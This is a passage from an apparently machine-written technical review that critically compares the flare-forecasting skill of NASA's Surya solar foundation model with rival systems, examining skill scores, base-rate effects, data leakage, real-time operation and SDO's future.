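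Surya also under-predicted flares in its developers' test, where it detected about 46% of flaring cases. It had a TSS of 0.44 and an HSS of 0.52 in that test, and it kept most of that skill in the outside test, which covered a solar cycle it was not trained on. This is the outside test's most favorable result for Surya, because the developers' test days were probably all from the previous cycle.

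### Separating skill from caution

Bauer and colleagues counted a forecast as an alarm when the model's predicted chance of a flare was 50% or more. Surya's low TSS may show only that 50% was a bad threshold for it.

A standard measure from signal detection theory gives a rough way to check. Suppose a model's raw scores for quiet cases form a bell curve, and those for flaring cases form another of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

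d′ = z(share of flaring cases caught) − z(share of quiet cases with a false alarm)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves d′ the same.

The published scores give a d′ of about 1.6 for P-CNN, 1.5 for Surya and ARENA, and 1.4 for the full-disc model. If the bell curves are a fair approximation, Surya's TSS would rise to about 0.54 at its best threshold, and all four models would score between 0.53 and 0.58. They would then be about equally good at telling flaring cases from quiet ones, and would differ mainly in how readily they give an alarm.

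In the developers' test, the same calculation gives 1.9 for Surya and 1.5 for AlexNet, a clear lead that the outside test doesn't reproduce. Surya's figure may be lower in the outside test partly because Bauer and colleagues left out the easiest cases to get right, the times when the Sun had no active regions.

The full-disc model's close result raises the most doubt about Surya's approach, because that model has only about 11 million parameters and no pretraining. Each pixel in its images covers about 8,000 kilometres, which is too coarse to show the sharp changes in magnetic field where flares start. Much of the skill in a day-ahead forecast may therefore come from knowing roughly how active the Sun is, which even a low-resolution image shows. If so, full resolution and a long pretraining run add little to this task.

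There are several reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Each of the other three models' scores comes from an ensemble, which averages the forecasts of five separately trained copies and usually does a little better than a single model. Bauer and colleagues trained only one copy of Surya, because of the computing required and because some of the data they would have used to check the other copies was in Surya's pretraining set. Surya's developers tried five ways of pooling its patches, and an outside group may not have found the best settings. P-CNN's scores come from its own paper, and its training data ran to 2019. Bauer and colleagues say the comparison is not a fully controlled benchmark, and they give no margin of error for Surya.

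### How ARENA finds the region

ARENA's main attraction is that it shows which active region is behind a forecast. It starts from a catalogue of the active regions visible at a given time, about seven on average, and cuts each one out of SuryaBench's images in seven channels. The small network turns each cut-out into a list of 512 numbers, hᵢ. An attention layer then gives each region a weight between 0 and 1:

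αᵢ = exp(a(hᵢ)) / Σ exp(a(hⱼ))

Here a is a function the model learns in training, and the sum covers all regions on the disc, so the weights add up to 1. ARENA averages the lists using these weights, and a small final network turns the result into a probability.

The training labels show only whether the Sun produced a strong flare, not which region produced it. Medical researchers use the same method, called multiple-instance learning, on tissue slides that are labelled as cancerous without marking where the cancer is. To perform well, the model has to learn which parts matter.

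ARENA had a median HSS of 0.45 and a median TSS of 0.61 on all the images from 2017 to 2024. When more than one region was visible, the region that flared received ARENA's highest weight in 87% of cases and was always among its top two.

The 87% covers only flares in 2017 whose source appears in a separate catalogue, though, and these seem to be the easier ones. Dropping the flares with no listed source removed about 70% of ARENA's misses but only 20% of its hits. Bauer and colleagues also don't compare ARENA with a simple rule, such as always picking the largest region.

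Many of ARENA's false alarms came just before or just after a run of correct ones. In July 2017, for example, the model gave one region a high weight for days, and the forecast probability stayed high until the region disappeared from view. The model had learned which regions tend to flare, but not when. For some of these false alarms, the flare fell only a few hours outside the 24-hour window. Any model that can identify dangerous regions but cannot predict when they will flare will make the same kind of error.

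### Surya with a different kind of image

A group led from the New Jersey Institute of Technology has used Surya for something other than flares. In *Cross-Modal Solar Image Synthesis*, Marena, Muñoz Jaramillo and colleagues (2026) fed it images of the Sun in infrared light from helium. Telescopes on the ground were taking such images before SDO existed, and the group wanted to reconstruct what SDO's ultraviolet cameras would have recorded in those years.

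Surya takes 13 channels at two times as input, but a helium image has one channel at one time. The team added a small network that expands the image to 13 channels, used its output for both times, and fine-tuned Surya with LoRA. The correlation between the predicted and real images was 0.82 to 0.89, depending on the wavelength. Maps of coronal holes were less accurate, with an intersection over union of 0.44. The predictions also smoothed away compact bright cores in active regions, and the team trained a separate network to restore such details.

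This shows that researchers can adapt Surya to an instrument it was not built for. It is weak evidence for the value of pretraining, because Marena and colleagues did not compare Surya with an untrained copy or a smaller network. The test images are also from December of 2012, 2013 and 2014, and Surya's pretraining data included SDO's images from those months. The model had therefore already trained on the kind of image it had to produce, from the same weeks. The study is also not fully independent, because Muñoz-Jaramillo led Surya's science team.

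### Rivals that learned from everyday data

Surya is based on the idea that a model should first be trained on solar data. Other groups have started from models already trained on ordinary photographs, videos or text, so they don't have to pretrain their own.

*Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* (Riggi, Romano and colleagues, 2025) adapted three pretrained models to day-ahead forecasts of strong flares. SigLIP2, trained on about 10 billion captioned images, received single magnetic maps of active regions. VideoMAE, trained on video clips, received sequences of 16 maps. Moirai2, trained on time series from fields such as energy, transport and finance, received a day of the Sun's X-ray brightness and a record of when flares had occurred.

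| Model | Input | TSS | HSS | Test cases with a strong flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | One magnetic map | 0.65 | 0.26 | 3.5% |
| VideoMAE | 16 magnetic maps | 0.60 | 0.21 | 2.7% |
| Moirai2 | X-ray brightness and past flares | 0.74 | 0.69 | 16.8% |

The video model did no better than the image model, even though it could follow how a region changed over 19 hours. Its TSS fell to 0.51 when the sequences covered about three days. Riggi and colleagues suggest that maps of the surface mostly record the slow build-up of energy, while the changes that set off a flare happen quickly and higher up. They also tested whether VideoMAE adapted poorly because it had learned from too few videos or the wrong kind. Retraining all its layers on solar data raised the TSS only to 0.64.

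Much of Moirai2's apparent lead, particularly on the HSS, comes from how common flares were in its test data. Its TSS and HSS imply that it caught about 81% of flaring cases and gave false alarms in 7% of quiet ones. At those rates, if only 3.5% of cases had flares, its HSS would be about 0.40 instead of 0.69, and its lead over SigLIP2 would shrink from 0.43 to about 0.13.

The score on the X-ray dataset may also be too high because of overlap between the training and test sets. The dataset has 20,755 day-long samples but covers only about 30 years, or 11,000 days, so many days must appear more than once, as recorded by different satellites. The shares of each flare class are the same in the training and test sets, which is what a random split within each class would produce. If Riggi and colleagues split the samples that way, some test days would also be in the training data.

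Still, the result points to a cheap source of information that Surya lacks: a record of the Sun's recent X-rays and flares.

### The language model with a near-perfect score

The most striking score comes from a system based on a chatbot model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JW-Flare*, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters that takes text and images. Each prompt contains 15 magnetic maps of an active region, covering three hours, along with the length of the polarity inversion line and the total magnetic flux. The model answers A if it predicts a flare within 24 hours and B if it doesn't.

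The team trained separate versions for different flare strengths. The X-class version was tested on 18,949 samples and caught all 79 positives, for a true skill statistic (TSS) of 0.95. It also gave 937 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms were correct. Most of the false alarms came before weaker flares, 290 before an M-class flare and 553 before a C-class flare. The other 94 came before no flare.

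The 79 samples described in the abstract as "79 X-class flares" represent far fewer flares. The test set has about one sample an hour, so four flares could produce 79 positive samples. A perfect record on so few flares is encouraging, but one more flare could have changed the score a lot.

Two other results in *JW-Flare* are more modest. The team compared models on flares of class C and above, using the same public images and the same test regions for each. A version of JW-Flare that takes a single map had a TSS of 0.60, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary image transformer and 0.53 for a much simpler method that uses numbers computed from the maps. And on SDO data from January to June 2024, after the end of the training period in 2018, JW-Flare's TSS was 0.64. It caught 71% of the positive cases, and 88% of its alarms were false. (The paper doesn't give the flare strength for this test, so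 it is unclear which earlier score to set it against.)

### Why a TSS of 0.70 may not beat 0.48

In August 2026, the same Beijing group released a dataset for region-by-region forecasts, with 2 million magnetic maps of 3,083 active regions from 2011 to 2025. In *JW-FD_V2*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained four standard models on these maps. For strong flares in the next 24 hours, the models had TSS values of 0.61 to 0.70, well above Surya's in either test, but 79% to 83% of their alarms were false.

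The table puts the best of these models, called Swin, next to the others. The figures marked "about" are worked out from published scores.

| Model | Forecast covers | Cases with a strong flare | TSS | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya, outside test | Whole disc | About 16% | 0.48 | 46% |
| P-CNN | Whole disc | About 16% | 0.58 | 61% |
| ARENA, 2017–2024 | Whole disc | About 24% | 0.61 | 53% |
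| SigLIP2 | One region | 3.5% | 0.65 | About 81% |
| Swin | One region | About 4–6% | 0.70 | 81% |
| Moirai2 | Whole disc | 16.8% | 0.74 | About 31% |

This table is not a reliable ranking, because the comparisons may be distorted. Shao and colleagues give the same warning about a similar table in their review, which includes Surya's published scores.

**Whole disc or one region.** A model that judges single regions gets credit for every small, quiet region it correctly dismisses. Swin catches 87% of flaring cases and gives a false alarm in 17% of quiet ones. Suppose someone used it to forecast for the whole Sun on a day with seven regions, and counted an alarm for any region as an alarm for the Sun. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a quiet day would be

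1 − 0.83⁷ = 0.73

On days with a flare, it would give an alarm about 96% of the time. Its TSS for the whole disc would be 0.96 − 0.73, or 0.23. A forecaster would raise the threshold to avoid this, and real errors are not independent because most false alarms come from the more active regions. But the example shows how far a score can fall when a forecast covers the whole Sun instead of one region. These region datasets also leave out regions more than 60 degrees from the centre of the disc, where forecasting is hardest, but a full-disc forecast has to cover them.

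**How common flares are.** When flares are rarer in the test data, a larger share of a model's alarms are false, as Bauer and colleagues found. They trained a second version of their ARENA model to judge each region separately and tested both versions on the same 2017 flares. The new version had the higher TSS, 0.85 compared with 0.79, but only 10% of its alarms were correct, compared with 23% for the original. Each quiet region that shared the disc with a flaring one counted as an extra negative case, which cut the share of positive cases from 3.9% to 1.2%. The same effect explains much of the gap between Surya and Swin. If strong flares followed only 5% of Surya's test images, about three quarters of its alarms would be false instead of 46%, with no change in the model.

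The *JW-FD_V2* team chose each model's threshold to give the highest TSS on a separate set of regions, which leads to many alarms. The outside test of Surya used a threshold of 50%. The *JW-FD_V2* team also trained Swin on ten versions of the same maps, capped at magnetic fields from 200 to 2,000 gauss. At a fixed threshold of 50%, its TSS varied from 0.60 to 0.67. That spread of 0.08 is as large as Surya's lead over AlexNet in the developers' test. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold hardly changed, and it was highest for the 2,000-gauss maps, which had one of the lower TSS values. So the cap seems to have affected where the 50% threshold fell more than how well the model separated the cases.

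Scores depend on which active regions and dates are in the test. When Riggi and colleagues retrained SigLIP2 five times on the same split of the data, the standard deviation of its TSS was 0.03. When they changed which regions were in the training and test sets, it rose to 0.17. A difference of 0.1 between two studies could therefore come entirely from the choice of regions. ARENA's TSS was 0.51 for 2020 to April 2023, 0.61 for 2017 to 2024, and 0.69 for 2017 alone. It rose to 0.79 when Bauer and colleagues removed the 2017 flares with no listed source.

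The meaning of a score also depends on how the data are split. *JW-FD_V2* assigns each active region to either training or testing, which prevents the most obvious leakage. But both sets come from the same years, and a region that returns after half a solar rotation out of sight gets a new number, so it could end up in both sets. This kind of test measures how a model handles new regions in familiar conditions. The outside test of Surya was harder because it covered a later solar cycle.

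*The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a TSS of 0.78 for X-class flares. The model had to tell X flares from C and M flares, in a test with no quiet cases. The dataset has only 527 X-class samples, but each of the five test sets has more than 1,000 because the team added rotated and mirrored copies. X flares made up about a third of the test cases, compared with 0.4% of the original data. The team divided the active regions between training and testing before making the copies, so none leaked from one to the other. Even so, the score is weak evidence of how the model would do on an ordinary day, when the main difficulty is recognising that no X flare is coming.

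Papers can report different scores for the same model. For strong flares, P-CNN's TSS is 0.58 in Bauer and colleagues' comparison, 0.61 in Riggi and colleagues' summary of earlier work and 0.62 in Shao and colleagues' review, while its HSS is 0.42 in all three. The scores may come from different versions of the model.

### What a fair comparison would need

The 2009 workshop run by Barnes and colleagues is still a good template for testing flare forecasts. A test of Surya and competing models would have to use observations from after 2019, when Surya's pretraining data end. It should cover whole years rather than selected weeks, including times when the Sun had no active regions.

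All the models would have to answer the same question. A model that gives a probability for each region can produce one for the whole Sun with the formula

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the n regions on the disc. This again assumes that regions flare independently, which is reasonable for a first comparison.

Each team should submit probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. The organisers could then use earlier data to set every model's threshold by the same rule. They could also report the share of flares caught and the share of false alarms along with the TSS and HSS. They should estimate the margin of error by resampling active regions or whole weeks, not single images.

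The test should also include the two simple baselines missing from the developers' test: a forecast that repeats the past day's activity, and a copy of Surya without pretraining. If possible, all models should be trained on the same years, and single models should be compared with each other rather than with ensembles.

Most of what the common test requires is already public, including the flare labels for 2020 to 2024, fine-tuned copies of Surya, and Riggi and colleagues' code and trained models. The main exception is P-CNN, whose developers have not released an implementation, according to Bauer and colleagues. Someone would have to rebuild it or ask its developers to run it on the test.

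## Evidence from real-time forecasting

All of Surya's published flare scores come from archived images. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of Surya issuing real-time forecasts at NASA, NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center or anywhere else. When NASA released the model, it presented it as a step towards operational forecasting, not as a working service. In Muñoz-Jaramillo's slides, "real time" refers to streaming SuryaBench's images from the cloud while researchers analyse them or train a model, not to forecasting. Shao and colleagues name Deep Flare Net and SolarFlareNet among their examples of practical flare forecasting systems, but they do not name Surya.

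NOAA's forecasters rely on the satellite that supplies Surya's data. According to Guhathakurta, they estimate flare probabilities partly from measurements that software extracts from HMI's maps of active regions. HMI's maps also supply the starting conditions for NOAA's main solar wind model.

### What a daily forecast demands

Real-time forecasts have to use the images available at the time. HMI's team releases a quick version of its magnetic maps first and a fully calibrated version later, and the correction for AIA's declining sensitivity has to be extended to the current day. Surya was trained on images that the SuryaBench team cleaned and corrected long after they were taken. The differences between those images and live ones may be small, but their effect on Surya's forecasts is unknown.

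Gaps in the data are a bigger problem. SuryaBench leaves out times with bad images, which a daily service can't do. Surya needs 26 good images for each forecast, 13 from each of two times, so one missing image stops it unless the operators substitute an older one. Some gaps are routine. The mission's blog, SDO is GO (2024), warns of missing data during calibration manoeuvres and describes the Moon covering about 5% of the solar disc in April 2024.

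Other outages last for weeks. On 26 November 2024, a chilled-water pipe burst and flooded the Stanford University centre that processes AIA and HMI data. The flood damaged about 20% of the database and data servers, according to Data Center Dynamics. SDO is GO's *JSOC Repairs are Complete, Normal Data Services have Resumed* (2025) reports that forecasters began receiving images every 15 minutes in early January and that normal service resumed on 4 February, ten weeks after the flood. Solar activity was close to its maximum at the time.

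A live forecast also has to go out at a fixed time, and it should give a calibrated probability, meaning that flares follow about 30% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance. Surya's published scores are for yes-or-no forecasts, so they don't measure calibration. The forecaster also has to keep a record of every forecast, including those for quiet days, and can't change the alarm threshold after seeing whether a flare occurred.

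### What live records show

Shao and colleagues put the TSS of human forecasters, such as those at NOAA, at 0.3 to 0.5 for major flares. This range is only a rough guide to NOAA's skill, because the review doesn't give the dates or alarm thresholds behind it, and one of the two works it cites, the study by Bloomfield and colleagues, mainly tested a statistical method. Surya's scores of 0.44 and 0.48 fall within the range, but they come from different days and perhaps a different definition of a major flare, so they can't show whether Surya would do better or worse than NOAA's forecasters.

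Deep Flare Net, a Japanese neural network, has one of the clearest live records. It updated its forecasts every six hours from January 2019 to June 2020. Only four M-class flares occurred in that time. The system predicted one of them and gave 28 false alarms, so 97% of its alarms for strong flares were wrong. An earlier version had a TSS of 0.80 for strong flares in an archive test published in 2018.

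Four flares are too few for a reliable score, and only some of the live results were worse than those in the archive test. For flares of class C and above, the system caught 27 of 38 in live use and had a higher TSS, 0.70 compared with 0.63 in the archive test.

The current solar cycle peaked in late 2024, and the next minimum should come around 2030. If Surya's developers wait a few more years to start issuing forecasts, they could have the same trouble collecting enough strong flares to judge the model.

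### LLMFlareNet and NASA's collected forecasts

NASA's Community Coordinated Modeling Center (CCMC) collects flare forecasts from several groups and publishes them on a scoreboard. *Operational Solar Flare Forecasting System Using an Explainable Large Language Model* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares these with forecasts from the team's own system, LLMFlareNet, for the same active regions and dates. Each forecast gives the chance of a strong flare in the 24 hours from midnight UTC.

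LLMFlareNet uses measurements of a region's magnetic field rather than images. Its input is ten measurements, such as the total flux and the share of the region's area with strong shear, repeated every 36 minutes over a day. A small layer converts each of the 40 sets into the format of a word for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The team kept three of BERT's layers and froze nearly all their weights, so only 52,230 of the system's 45.7 million parameters changed in training. The final forecast is the average from ten copies, trained on different splits of data from May 2010 to February 2022.

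The evidence that BERT, a model of English text, helps LLMFlareNet forecast flares is weak. In archive tests, LLMFlareNet had a TSS of 0.720, compared with 0.686 when random weights replaced BERT's pretrained ones and 0.674 when BERT was removed. These differences are about as large as the variation between the ten data splits (standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06). A version that used only one measurement, the magnetic flux near the polarity inversion line, still scored 0.668.

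The comparison with CCMC covers 275 cases from February 2022 to June 2024. Each case is one region on one day, and a strong flare followed 20 of the cases. Li and colleagues averaged all the forecasts that CCMC had for each case. The counts below follow from their published rates.

| | LLMFlareNet | CCMC average |
|---|---|---|
| Flaring cases caught, out of 20 | 17 | 14 |
| False alarms, out of 255 quiet cases | 71 | 51 |
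| Alarms that were correct | 19% | 22% |
| TSS | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| HSS | 0.222 | 0.245 |

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their system, LLMFlareNet, "significantly outperforms" CCMC. It caught three more flaring cases but gave 20 more false alarms, and the CCMC average has the higher HSS. Each flaring case changes the TSS by 0.05, so the lead would have disappeared if two of them had gone the other way. The team also chose each system's alarm threshold afterwards, to give the highest TSS on these same cases. And the 275 cases are far from a complete daily record, because they cover more than two years near solar maximum, when several regions were usually visible at once.

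It is also unclear how many of LLMFlareNet's forecasts in the comparison were made in real time. The training data end before the test begins, which rules out the most obvious data leakage. But the design draws on a method published in 2023, so the team almost certainly calculated the 2022 forecasts later, whereas CCMC's were made at the time.

The comparison with SolarFlareNet, another public system, is larger. It covers 1,053 cases, 84 of which were followed by a strong flare. LLMFlareNet's TSS was 0.661 and SolarFlareNet's was 0.257. SolarFlareNet had scored above 0.83 for day-ahead forecasts in its developers' archive tests. Such a large drop is a good reason not to assume that Surya would score as well in daily use as it did on archive data, though the 0.257 comes from a rival team and the two tests used different cases.

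LLMFlareNet also illustrates the problem of calibration. Because flares are rare, the team gave them extra weight in training, so that flaring and quiet cases counted equally overall. This inflates the probabilities. If the model is otherwise perfect, the real chance of a flare, p, follows from its output, q, and the actual flare rate, r:

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] × [r / (1 − r)]

The system's website gave one region a 91% chance of a strong flare on 26 June 2023. If flares occurred at the 7.3% rate in the CCMC comparison, the real chance would be about 44%, so a user who took the 91% at face value could easily overreact. Anyone who runs Surya live would need to check its probabilities for the same kind of error.

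### How long SDO will last

Surya can't forecast without SDO, which is in its seventeenth year in orbit. NASA is contracted to pay Stanford to operate and calibrate HMI and to run the data centre until 30 September 2027. That is the firmest date for SDO's future, but the satellite could keep working well beyond it.

SDO may lose its funding before its hardware fails. In March 2026, NASA Watch's *Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO)* (2026) reposted an unsigned message from someone on the HMI team. According to the message, NASA had cut SDO's 2026 budget by 18% and asked the mission to plan for a cut of almost 50% over the following three years. The message says the HMI team would shrink from about 12 full-time posts to fewer than six, too few to keep the instrument calibrated, and that no follow-on mission is planned. These were planning figures from one side of a budget dispute, but they fit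 a wider policy. In June 2026, the AAS Solar Physics Division (2026), which represents US solar physicists, asked NASA to reconsider a plan to wind missions down quickly after their first phase, in a letter that doesn't name SDO.

Other instruments could replace some of Surya's inputs, but the model would need retraining. NOAA's GOES satellites carry an ultraviolet imager with six channels. Four match Surya's (94, 131, 171 and 304 Å), and a fifth, at 195 Å, is close to AIA's 193 Å. The sixth, at 284 Å, has no exact match but shows gas of a similar temperature to Surya's 211 and 335 Å channels. The imager has no equivalent for 1600 Å. Each of its pixels covers the area of about 17 of Surya's. The supply of GOES images looks more secure than SDO's, since NOAA's *SWO Flyout Chart April 2026* (2026) lists four GOES satellites launched from 2016 to 2024.

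For the magnetic maps, the GONG network of six ground telescopes measures the line-of-sight field and the velocity of the gas, also at lower resolution. Its maps depend on the weather and the steadiness of the air. GONG doesn't routinely provide all three components of the field, but an instrument on China's ASO-S satellite, launched in 2022, does.

GOES and GONG would therefore supply about seven of Surya's 13 channels. Surya needs all 13, so an operator would have to fill the rest with invented values, which were not in its training data. Fine-tuning is more promising, because Marena and colleagues have already adapted Surya to a single infrared channel. The lower resolution may not matter much for day-ahead forecasts either, since a small network did well with shrunken images in the outside test. But researchers need images of the same moments from the old and new instruments to train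 the replacement, so the best time to collect and test them is while SDO still works.

### What users could do with a warning

A common rule from weather forecasting helps to show who would benefit. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L if a flare occurs. Acting makes sense when the chance of a flare is higher than

C / L

In the outside test, a strong flare followed 54% of Surya's alarms and about 8% of its no-flare forecasts. At those rates, acting on Surya's alarms saves the most money if protection costs between 8% and 54% of the loss it prevents. Constant protection is cheaper below that range, and no protection is cheaper above it. Both limits would be lower in years with less solar activity.

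A typical strong flare causes little loss. According to Shao and colleagues, NOAA issues alerts only for flares of class M5 or above, and by NOAA's counts about four in five strong flares are weaker than that. A forecast with a higher threshold would be more useful to most users.

Satellite operators could use two hours' notice to postpone an orbit change or a software update and call in extra staff. With a day's notice, they could reschedule the work and plan for less accurate GPS and more drag in low orbits. A false alarm does little harm if the operator only puts an engineer on call, but switching off an instrument can lose hours of paid service. Flare forecasts also don't directly cover particles or geomagnetic storms, the main threats to satellites.

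Airlines mainly risk losing high-frequency radio on long routes over oceans and the poles. Two hours' warning is enough to add fuel or change a route before take-off, and to remind crews already in the air to check their satellite link. A one-day warning is harder to use because it doesn't say when the flare will come, and the blackout may last only an hour. Checking the backup radio takes almost no effort, but rerouting every polar flight for a day would waste a lot of fuel on a false alarm.

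Astronauts could delay a spacewalk or return to the airlock with two hours' notice. Spacewalks often last more than six hours, so the crew would need updated forecasts throughout. A day's notice would let planners reschedule the spacewalk, but this would use up crew time, which is scarce on a short mission to the Moon. The danger is greater there because the Earth's magnetic field no longer protects the crew, and Guhathakurta notes that particle levels can rise by orders of magnitude within minutes to hours of a large eruption. But NOAA counts fewer than one radiation storm for every 20 strong flares, so a crew that took shelter for every strong flare would nearly always do so needlessly, even if the flare forecasts were perfect.
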